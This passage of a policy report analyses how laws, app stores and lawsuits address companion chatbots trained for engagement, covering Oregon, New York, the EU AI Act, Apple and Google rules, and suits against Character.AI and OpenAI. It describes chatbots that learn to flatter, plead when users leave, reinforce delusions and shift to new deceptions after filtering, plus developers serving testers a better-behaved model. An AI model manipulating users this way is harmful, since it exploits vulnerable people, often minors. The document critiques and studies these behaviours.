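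| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Minors | Simulated relationships that create dependence; memory | Likely effect | Not expressly |
| China (December 2025 draft) | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Design goals such as inducing dependence | Aim, for design goals | Partial, through design goals and consent |

### One model under three rules

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to maximise the chance that the user replies within ten minutes, a signal that Meta considered unsafe to optimise directly. The chatbot learns to get replies by adding teasers to answers that are already complete, flattering users about bad plans, and pleading when they leave. A fifteen-year-old starts using it, and the company knows her age.

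| | Oregon | New York | AI Act, Article 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaser | Probably lawful | Lawful unless it overrides a guardrail | Lawful without significant harm |
| Flattery | Unlawful only as an "affirmation" meant to maximise time | Unlawful | Unlawful only if the bad plan is likely to do significant harm |
| Pleading | Unlawful without reasonable measures to prevent it | Unlawful | Lawful without significant harm |
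| Training for replies | Lawful, but useful as evidence | Lawful | Lawful |
| The same behaviour towards an adult | Lawful | Lawful after an age check | Same test as for a minor |

Oregon's law covers the pleading well because it describes that behaviour closely. It is harder to apply to the flattery. The training label is good evidence that the company wanted longer conversations, but the company trained the model to get replies and never asked for flattery. The model learned to flatter because flattery drew replies. A court would have to decide whether the company's purpose in training the model also counts as the purpose of the flattery.

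New York's attorney general would not have that problem, since she would only need to show a flattering output. But the company can then filter out the flattery and keep the same reward, and the model may find another way, not on the list, to get replies, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did when it switched to a new deception after filtering.

Article 5 is the only one of the three that protects an adult who has passed an age check, and it covers any manipulative technique, including ones not yet invented. It would apply if, for example, a companion chatbot manipulated a user into giving up her medication, but it is of little use when the chatbot keeps her talking forty minutes longer than she wanted on an ordinary evening.

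None of the three forbids the engagement reward itself. A one-sentence rule could, for example by banning operators from training a model on whether minors keep writing or come back. Inspectors could check compliance by examining the labels used for the reward model, though outsiders could not. The rule would still leave a gap, because Meta's annotators rank responses by how engaging they seem, and a model can learn much the same habits from those rankings. It would therefore work best alongside limits on outputs, which cover the habits however the model learned them.

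### Vague words and single mistakes

Critics most often complain that companies cannot tell what the laws forbid. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays one of the organisation's examples, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of them for doing so. The law does not make clear whether that is harmless support or banned flattery. The Reason Foundation made a similar complaint about Washington's bill in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) and asked for objective, testable requirements tied to concrete product features.

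The complaint is strongest where the law has no tolerance for error. If a chatbot flatters in one reply out of every 1,000, and each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance that a teenager who receives 1,500 replies in a month gets at least one flattering reply is:

1 − 0.999^1,500 ≈ 78%

A product that sends minors a million replies a month would produce about 1,000 flattering ones. If each counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a month. The law prohibits a "design feature", and an operator could argue that a stray reply is not one, but Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum also considers this point uncertain.

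New York's attorney general has the power to write regulations, which could settle much of what the law leaves unclear. Her office knows the law well, since lawmakers wrote it in partnership with her, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill. Regulations could define flattery by a test, such as whether the chatbot's praise stays the same when a plan gets worse, and set a tolerated rate. They would also have to specify who or what scores the replies, because Singh and colleagues found that two language models could score the same replies very differently.

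### Free speech

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language in New York's bill raises First Amendment concerns, Brinsa reports. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill, partly because it covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, so protecting minors does not automatically justify restricting expression.

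Supporters can answer that the law regulates how a commercial product behaves and leaves the company free to publish its views. It is unclear whether judges will agree, or whether a chatbot's output counts as the company's speech. A ban on outputs framed as "personal opinions" is easier to challenge because it depends on what the chatbot tells the user. California's time limits and its ban on push notifications apply to every conversation, so they should be easier to defend.

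### Adults and age checks

A lonely adult may want a companion that says it missed them, and may resent lawmakers intervening. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, says these bills "seek to regulate loneliness". So far, American rules mostly deal with this objection by leaving adults alone. They therefore mainly protect children, even though researchers have studied children least. Children are, however, less able than adults to judge what they are agreeing to.

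Adults still give up some privacy if they must prove their age. New York requires operators to offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information after the check. These protections help, but an operator that outsources the check still has to find an equally trustworthy company. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but courts may be less willing to accept them for a very different product, such as a homework assistant.

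California lets an operator avoid checking ages if it gives all users the main protections for children, including a two-hour daily limit. Few companies would impose that limit on adults. The state's other option relies on age information from operating systems and app stores.

### Losing useful warmth

Rules to stop chatbots from encouraging attachment can also make them less helpful. In another Future of Privacy Forum example relayed by Brinsa, a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks on Tuesday whether a chocolate bar is safe. New York's twelve-hour rule may prevent the chatbot from using what the child said on Monday. The same rule could stop it from taking into account that the child had talked about suicide the night before.

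Lawmakers could fix this and keep the restriction. New York's list has no exception for safety, but the KIDS Act proposal allows a chatbot to reuse earlier information when safety requires it, and SB 1119's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety.

Tone is harder to fix with an exception. A company worried about a $25,000 penalty may train its model to respond to a frightened child with a list of phone numbers. Judging by Kirk and colleagues' trial, the average adult would probably lose little from a less warm chatbot, but nobody has run a similar trial with teenagers, some of whom may have no one else to tell. Washington's wording leaves more room for kindness than New York's because it restricts only excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use, and it lets a chatbot ask a child how they are feeling.

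## Using app stores as gatekeepers

Apple and Google can reject a companion app before anyone downloads it, whereas prosecutors can act only after it has broken a law. The two companies can also set conditions that the law does not require. So far, neither has used this power against engagement tuning. Their rules deal mainly with sexual, violent or deceptive content, and neither company asks developers how they trained their models.

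### What the stores control

Developers submit apps to Apple's App Store with screenshots, a description and answers to a questionnaire that determines the app's age rating. Apple can reject an app, hold back later updates or remove it. It also takes a commission on most digital subscriptions sold inside apps. Google has similar powers over apps in its Play Store, although people can install Android apps from elsewhere.

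In 2025 Apple stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse, according to the notices collected under Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. The notices don't include a separate figure for chatbots.

### Apple's rules for chatbots

Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, last fully dated February 2026 and amended in June and October, make developers responsible for any chatbot their app offers. These are the guidelines that come closest to engagement tuning:

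| Guideline | What Apple requires | Possible use against engagement tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.7, chatbots | Filter objectionable material, let users report it, and keep minors from content above the app's age rating | Little, unless Apple considers pleading objectionable |
| 4.5.4, notifications | Get users' consent before sending promotional notifications | Could cover "I miss you" messages, if Apple counts them as promotion |
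| 5.1.2, personal data | Get further consent before using data for a new purpose, unless the law explicitly permits it | Could restrict training on users' chats |
| 5.6, code of conduct | Never "prey on users" or engage in manipulative practices | Broad enough to cover guilt and pleading |

The data rule is the only one of these that could affect training. If a company collects messages to answer them, using them to learn which answers keep people writing is arguably a new purpose. But the company can avoid the problem by asking for consent to "improve the service" at sign-up.

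Apple's ban on manipulative practices is more promising because it would apply regardless of how the chatbot learned the behaviour. But Apple does not define manipulation, and its examples all concern money or data, such as tricking people into unwanted purchases. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a character that says "Please don't leave" breaks the rule.

None of Apple's guidelines mentions emotional dependence or model training, and they treat engagement as desirable. Developers should keep an approved app "functional and engaging to new and existing customers", and they may reward users for completing a level or watching an advertisement. They may not make subscribers check in a certain number of times to get what they have paid for. In June 2026 Apple added that it may remove apps in crowded categories if they "do not attract customers", according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates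 App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple's examples of these categories include dating and fortune telling but not companion apps.

### Google's rules for AI-generated content

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy explicitly covers apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. Developers must prevent the chatbot from producing prohibited content, including anything that facilitates the exploitation or abuse of children, and must let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. The policy mentions engagement once, as a reason developers might add AI to their apps.

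A report button works for replies that users find offensive, but it is unlikely to catch flattery, which people rarely flag.

The rating topics listed in a June 2024 copy of Google's *Ratings questionnaire help* include violence, sexual material, gambling venues and digital purchases, but not emotional dependence.

### How a companion gets its age rating

Apple calculates age ratings from developers' own answers, according to its *Set an app age rating*. Developers can raise the resulting rating but not lower it, according to AppleInsider's *App Store developers must now provide age rating details*. They must also consider chatbots when reporting how often sensitive content appears, 9to5Mac reports.

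Since 16 November 2026, the questionnaire has included "Dating and Relationships", a category that covers AI companions as well as dating between people. *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps* (Moon, 2026) reported the change, which applies to every app by 12 January 2027. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* describes these companions as persistent characters that engage users in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". Any app with such a companion gets a minimum rating of 18+.

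Apple does not ask about simulated friendship. The table shows how several features of companion apps affect the standard rating.

| Feature | Minimum rating |
| --- | --- |
| Romantic or sexual companion | 18+ |
| Frequent simulated gambling | 18+ |
| Frequent medical or treatment information | 16+ |
| Social media feed | 13+ |
| Loot boxes, which sell random virtual items | 9+ |
| Self-care or wellness advice | 9+ |
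| A "best friend" that pleads when the user leaves | No effect |
| A model trained to get replies | No effect |

A developer could therefore answer every question honestly and get a 4+ rating for a chatbot that begs children to keep talking, as long as the chatbot avoided romance and the other listed content.

Ratings also depend on developers answering accurately. In July 2025 Platformer reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was rated 12+ in the App Store even though xAI had just added a sexualised companion. The new category should make such a low rating harder to justify.

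An auditor could check ratings systematically by repeating Rauh and colleagues' walk-throughs of five companion apps, working out the rating that each app's content requires, and comparing it with the one displayed. The researchers took the apps from the Play Store and recorded their content as well as their dark patterns. Linky's opening screen included character descriptions suggesting incest, and its game centre had slot-machine games. Under Apple's current questions, even infrequent simulated gambling requires a rating of at least 13+.

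Apple also offers parents Time Allowances, which limits how long children spend in certain kinds of app. According to *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games*, Apple classifies apps as entertainment or games by the category the developer chose for the store, and as social media by whether they have a social feed. A companion app listed under "Lifestyle" might fall into none of these categories.

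### Reviewing a companion app

Suppose a company submits an app whose character, Luna, acts as the user's best friend. The company has trained Luna's model on whether users reply. It gives the reviewer a working demo account and notes on any features that aren't obvious. The reviewer then opens the app and sends Luna a few messages.

| What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer cannot see |
| --- | --- |
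| Menus, rewards and subscription offers | The A/B tests that led the company to choose them |
| Luna's replies to a new user | Her replies to a lonely user after six months |
| The developer's rating answers and privacy policy | The reward model's labels and weights |
| The model running on the day of the review | The model that replaces it next month |

A short review can easily miss even obvious behaviour. Replika gave manipulative replies to 31 per cent of the goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' test. At that rate, a reviewer who says goodbye once has a 69 per cent chance of missing the behaviour. Five independent goodbyes would reduce that chance to 0.69^5, or about 16 per cent.

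Some reviews may be very short. In a post on Apple's developer forum titled *Guideline 1.2*, a developer complained that an app spent five minutes in review before Apple rejected it, and that server records showed little real testing. In another post, *Repeated Guideline 1.4.1 Rejections*, a developer wrote that reviewers had treated a message saying the app was "here and ready to listen" as medical advice. These are two frustrated developers' accounts, so they can't show how Apple usually reviews chatbots, but the second suggests that a rule against emotional manipulation could also lead Apple to reject apps for ordinary supportive messages.

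A bigger problem is that the model normally runs on the company's servers, so the company can replace it without submitting a new version of the app. OpenAI, for example, released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within a week.

In October 2026 Apple clarified its ban on hiding features from reviewers and adding them after approval. The clarification, guideline 2.5.19, targets "bait-and-switch" apps, such as one that passes review as a photo editor and then starts generating nude images of real people. A company that switched on a romantic mode after approval would probably break this rule. It is much less clear whether clingier behaviour from an existing model counts as a new feature.

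### Laws that make stores check ages

Texas has gone furthest in making app stores responsible for children's downloads. Its App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420, requires stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Apple already offered parents this kind of control through Ask to Buy, described in its *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025), but its use was optional.

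The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it shortly beforehand, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas app store age verification law can take effect, appeals court rules*). An appeals court temporarily lifted the block on 28 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Enforcement of App Store Accountability Act (SB 2420) permitted via stay*). On 4 June, the court allowed Texas to enforce the law while the appeal continues.

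In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that app listings propose commercial transactions even when an app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech than of other speech, so Texas needs to show only a "reasonable fit" between its rules and the aim of protecting children. The court was predicting who will win the appeal, not issuing a final ruling, and one of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.

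Other states have similar laws. After Judge Pitman's ruling, Apple told developers that they could also use its age tools to comply with laws taking effect in Utah and Louisiana in 2026. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, is less demanding. From 1 January 2027, the operating system must ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, then tell apps which age bracket the user is in. The Act does not require identity documents or a parent's consent for each download.

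Ambrose argues for an optional "child flag", similar to California's approach, that parents would set once on a device and apps would have to check. Adults would not have to prove their age, but the flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on. Apple has opposed the Texas law on similar privacy grounds, arguing that people would have to hand over sensitive information just to download a weather app.

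These laws matter for engagement tuning because many state restrictions on chatbots apply only when an operator knows a user is a minor. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* describes how a device can work out an age range from the birth date on the user's account and share it with an app. An operator that receives "under 16" would struggle to claim it didn't know the user was a minor. However, the signal is only as accurate as the birth date, and it doesn't show how the chatbot treats the child.

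Parental consent has the same weakness. The Texas law requires stores to show parents an app's age rating and the content behind it, but the developer supplies both. A developer that applies widely used industry standards consistently and in good faith is not liable if the rating is wrong. If those standards ignore emotional dependence, parents can consent without being told about it.

### Telling parents about a new model

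The Texas law also requires developers to notify stores of significant changes, which can mean asking parents for consent again. A change is significant if, for example, it "materially changes the functionality or user experience" of the app. The Fifth Circuit interpreted this as a change that could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using the app. Many parents would want to know if a homework helper started asking their child to stay and chat.

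But the court also describes the duty as covering changes to an app's terms of service or privacy policy. A company can retrain a model without changing either document, so it might argue that it has nothing to report. Apple leaves the decision to developers, who have little reason to interrupt users with another consent request.

### When stores have acted against chatbots

Apple has intervened over AI features since at least 2023, when it delayed an update to the email app BlueMail that used ChatGPT to draft messages. Apple wanted a 17+ rating or content filtering because the AI might produce material unsuitable for children, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023). Apple soon approved the update after the developer assured it that the app moderated content.

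In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their app stores after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. MacRumors reports that Apple threatened to remove Grok under its rules on user-generated content. In June, Apple strengthened those rules to require developers to remove prohibited material from their apps and provide a plan for improvement. Apple can keep an app out of the store until the developer shows progress. Moon (2026) reported in *Apple updates App Store rules* that in October Apple explicitly prohibited AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented.

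Apple's threat to remove Grok shows that it is willing to challenge a well-known company, at least in private. But all of these disputes concerned content that a reviewer can recognise in a single reply or image, so they provide little evidence of how Apple would handle a chatbot that every user finds pleasant and some cannot stop using.

### What stores cannot reach

Most chatbots work well in a browser, so they usually remain available after their apps are removed from a store. Apple's guidelines even direct developers who dislike its rules to "the open Internet". Removal would still hurt a company that makes companion chatbots, since it would lose new downloads from the store, but people already attached to a character would have a strong reason to follow it to the web.

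Chatbots inside other apps are even harder for app stores to police. Apple is very unlikely to remove WhatsApp just because one of Meta's AI characters flatters teenagers. It would need a smaller penalty, such as making Meta switch off the characters for minors.

In the EU, developers can also distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces or their own websites. Apple still checks these apps against a shorter set of rules, which includes the chatbot guideline and the ban on manipulative practices, so it could enforce a rule against pleading there too.

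The stores also earn commission on the subscriptions they would be policing. Apple's standard rate was 30 per cent in mainland China and Taiwan until 2026, when it fell to 25 per cent in mainland China and 26 per cent in Taiwan. In China, the rate for subscriptions that renew after the first year fell from 15 to 12 per cent. Sensor Tower projected that generative AI apps would bring in $4 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of it went through the stores, commissions of 15 to 30 per cent would earn Apple and Google between $600 million and $1.2 billion. This income is a reason not to rely on the stores' goodwill, though it does not show that they have enforced their rules leniently.

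Giving the stores more responsibility would also give Apple and Google more power over their competitors. Google makes Gemini, and Apple is opening its own chatbot, Siri AI, to outside developers. Apple says in its guidelines that it will reject apps that go "over the line", and quotes a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". A rule that vague would let either company hold back a rival's chatbot for behaviour it tolerates in its own.

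### A rule that stores could enforce

A workable rule would separate what a store can test from what only an auditor with access to company records can verify.

| Requirement | Who checks | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare any simulated friend or confidant, even without romance | The store | Use the app and compare it with the rating answers |
| Sign a statement of which user signals train the model or help choose between versions | An independent auditor | Inspect the reward labels and release records |
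| Report any change to those signals, and any new model that behaves clearly differently on a standard test | The store and the auditor | Repeat the test on the live app; inspect the records |

The signed statement could reuse the first few lines of the one-page disclosure described earlier. Because the statement concerns the model, it would also give people some information about the same chatbot on the web.

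Apple already runs checks that rely on others' expertise. It requires gambling apps in Brazil to provide a government betting licence, and health apps in the United States and much of Europe to declare whether they are regulated medical devices. Existing health apps that have not made this declaration by early 2027 will be unable to submit updates. Apple could similarly check that an auditor's report on a companion chatbot is genuine and current, without inspecting the reward model. California's independent audits could eventually supply some of these reports.

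Requiring notice of every new model would be useless, because companies release them too often for anyone to read the notices. It would be better to require notice only when an app's behaviour changes by more than a set amount. For example, a store could measure how often an app replies manipulatively when a user says goodbye. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, the store would need about 140 goodbyes before the change and 140 after it. Testing all 337 companion apps that were active in July 2025 would take about 47,000 goodbyes per round. A script could send these, and people would then need to check a sample of the labels that mark replies as manipulative or not.

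The store would have to keep its prompts secret and use accounts that developers could not recognise, including some with a teenager's age range. Otherwise a developer could serve the testers a better-behaved model. The store should also publish the threshold, give reasons when an app fails and allow an appeal to someone outside the store's own company. That company should put its own chatbots through the same test and have an outside auditor publish the results.

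Apple and Google could adopt most of this without a new law. If they don't, a state could require it, and the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would help the state defend the requirement if that reasoning survives the appeal. Requiring a factual statement in an app listing looks more like ordinary commercial regulation than a ban on what a chatbot may tell its users. If the statement were false, the store could also remove the app for that reason alone, without deciding how much affection a chatbot may show.

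## Enforcing the rules and suing after harm

People who believe a chatbot has injured them can sue under existing product liability and negligence law, which covers defective and careless design. Governments can also act under consumer protection and data protection law. In the main cases, no court or regulator has yet found that training for engagement injured anyone. Judges have let claims proceed without deciding whether they are true, Character.AI has settled with several families, and Italy has fined Replika's maker for privacy failures.

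### What each law requires

| Law | What the claimant must prove | Training records that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product liability for defective design | The chatbot is a product, its design is defective, and the defect caused an injury | Results for versions with less weight on engagement |
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury | Warnings from staff, missing safety tests, reasons for releasing a version |
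| Unfair practices (US Federal Trade Commission Act) | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | A/B results on use, and any measures of wellbeing |
| Deceptive practices (same Act) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices | Internal goals that contradict public statements |
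| Data protection (the EU's GDPR) | The company had no legal basis for using personal data, or broke another duty; a fine requires no injury | Reward labels made from users' chats, and the privacy notice those users saw |

Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. In California, plaintiffs can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, they can show that its design caused their injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would be difficult for a company that had rejected an equally accurate but less flattering version. OpenAI could answer that its older, less flattering versions of GPT-4o were worse at mathematics and coding.

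Negligence depends on what the company knew and did. Some testers thought version HH of GPT-4o felt off, and the company released it without a sycophancy test. Those facts would matter more in a negligence claim than the reward weights.

### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to win, so Conway did not find that the app was defective.

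Garcia alleged that the company had used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so obtain more data for its models, which comes close to describing engagement tuning. The judge let this claim proceed as one for unjust enrichment, or profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that almost every business uses customer data to encourage repeat visits. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, which should worry companies that supply models for other firms' companion apps.

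The parties settled in January 2026, with no admission of liability, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A trial had been due in November. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the companies also settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Because of the settlements, no jury examined how Character.AI trained its models.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, in the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. The state alleges that the product is defective and that the company did not disclose that it was training its model on children's data, according to MLex's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot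 safety (US)*.

Character.AI is being sold in bankruptcy. It filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, apps and AI models, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The offer includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court has not yet approved either sale but has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both sales around 31 December.

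The company says it is not selling user data to a data buyer, because the accounts would move with a working service. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract for bidders included none of these conditions, though the court could still add protections when it approves the sale.

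The buyer will get the models but not the accounts of under-18s. If Kentucky is right that the company trained on children's chats, the buyer would get models shaped by those chats, though not the chats themselves.

Bankruptcy also makes it harder to collect damages. It generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must share what is left with other creditors. Governments can usually continue enforcing public protection laws, but they can't simply collect a money judgment ahead of everyone else.

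### The suits against OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in order to keep users engaged. No court has decided whether that is true. In February 2026 a judge grouped their case with eleven others, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, but Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to run them together.

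Lawyers for the families who asked to have the cases grouped made engagement central to their argument. Their memorandum to the court alleges that OpenAI's design fostered dependency through stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". The lawyers will need OpenAI's records to establish whether training produced any such insistence.

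*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that there were about two dozen suits, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the litigation, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026).

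A related case is going ahead in federal court over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people were plotting against him. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of a parallel one in state court, but the judge refused, Courthouse News reports. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

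### State attorneys general and the FTC

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Engagement is secondary, but the states cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase use and build dependency.

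Deception is easier to prove than a design defect because the state can compare a company's public statements with its internal records, and generally doesn't have to show that a particular training choice injured a particular person. For example, if a state challenged OpenAI's statement that its goal "isn't to hold your attention", it would naturally look to the company's release criteria and staff targets for evidence. But a company can avoid this kind of claim by promising the public less.

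The attorneys general have also made it harder for companies to claim they were unaware of the risks. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, 42 of them wrote to more than a dozen technology companies urging stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. A company that received the letter and did not test for sycophancy would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

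Advocacy groups have filed complaints with the FTC about companion apps. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project complained that Replika used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence. That June, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about chatbots posing as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platform. These complaints are requests for an investigation. The FTC does not have to act on them, and they do not establish how the companies trained their models.

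### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks, though it said it excluded minors. Luka's later age checks were still deficient. Luka's appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine.

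None of the findings concerns engagement, but the authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, including which kinds of data it used and what it did to protect them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that this inquiry may examine the legal basis for data use throughout the model's lifecycle. The inquiry could reveal whether Luka used chats as training labels, but Luka could train for engagement and still comply with data protection law if it had a valid legal basis.

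### Linking a training choice to one injury

A plaintiff who blames engagement tuning has to prove that the training changed the chatbot's behaviour, that the injured person encountered the changed behaviour, and that it contributed to the injury. In California, the behaviour must have been a "substantial factor" in the injury but need not be the only cause. Contribution is usually the hardest of the three to prove, because people in a crisis often have other problems, such as illness or a break-up.

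Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI began releasing HH, so that version can't have contributed to his death. The A/B results for HH may still show what OpenAI valued, but his parents need records about the versions he used.

A/B results are good evidence that a change in training altered average behaviour, and they can show that the company knew. They say less about one person. Suppose that 10 in every million users of an old version have a crisis, compared with 15 in every million users of a new one. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the share of crises among the new version's users that would not otherwise have happened is:

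share due to the new version = (15 − 10) ÷ 15 ≈ 33%

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a plaintiff with only this evidence would probably lose, even though the new version caused five extra crises per million users. The share of crises caused by the new version passes 50 per cent only if that version more than doubles the risk. At 25 crises per million, the share would be 60 per cent. Evidence about the individual, such as messages showing that they had been well until the update, can raise or lower these odds.

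Ordinary A/B tests are also far too small to measure such rare events. A company would need about 8 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per million at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A test that found no increase in crises among 50,000 users would therefore be poor evidence for the defence.

Replaying the plaintiff's conversation would be more informative. Suppose a chatbot told a man not to confide in his family. An expert could feed the conversation up to that reply into the version he used and into one trained without the engagement reward, and generate 1,000 replies from each. If the first version gave similar advice 60 times and the second 15 times, then under the formula above, 75 per cent of the first version's 60 replies would be attributable to the engagement reward. The version he used would still have shaped the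 earlier conversation, and the test couldn't show how the advice affected him. It also requires both versions' weights, so plaintiffs should ask early for an order to preserve them.

### Free speech, platform immunity and misuse

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway let the company raise that argument but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. *The Listener's First Amendment* stresses that she declined to decide the question so early in the case and did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. The case settled with the question still open.

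The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. Courts have drawn a similar line for social media. A Minnesota judge let the state's suit against TikTok proceed in 2026 because it concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

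The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot. TikTok can change autoplay without changing its videos, but engagement tuning works by changing the chatbot's words. Goldman considers the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court dismissed claims that Roblox was addictive and wrote that free speech protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". A plaintiff's best response is probably to challenge the reward used in tuning. A reward for getting replies does not depend on which ideas a reply contains, so a court could treat it as a design choice even though it affects what users read.

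Platform immunity looks like a weaker defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects companies from liability for information that someone else provides. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* argues that it fits chatbots poorly because the model generates the harmful text itself. Best Law Firms says the judge in *Garcia* rejected an immunity claim, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says she did not address Section 230. The second account fits the published discussions of her ruling. The defence may be stronger where a user wrote the character's instructions, as often happens on Character.AI.

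OpenAI has also blamed misuse. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safeguards. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Misuse can reduce or defeat a claim, but usually not if the company should have foreseen it. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen teenagers using ChatGPT alone.

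A company might also argue that nobody told the model to flatter or plead. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from using the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### SB 243 and orders that change a model

SB 243 lets people sue an operator if they are injured because it broke the law. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and can ask for an injunction. A minor who proved that 30 missed break reminders had injured her could claim at least $30,000. But SB 243 doesn't restrict training, so nobody can use it to sue over an engagement reward alone.

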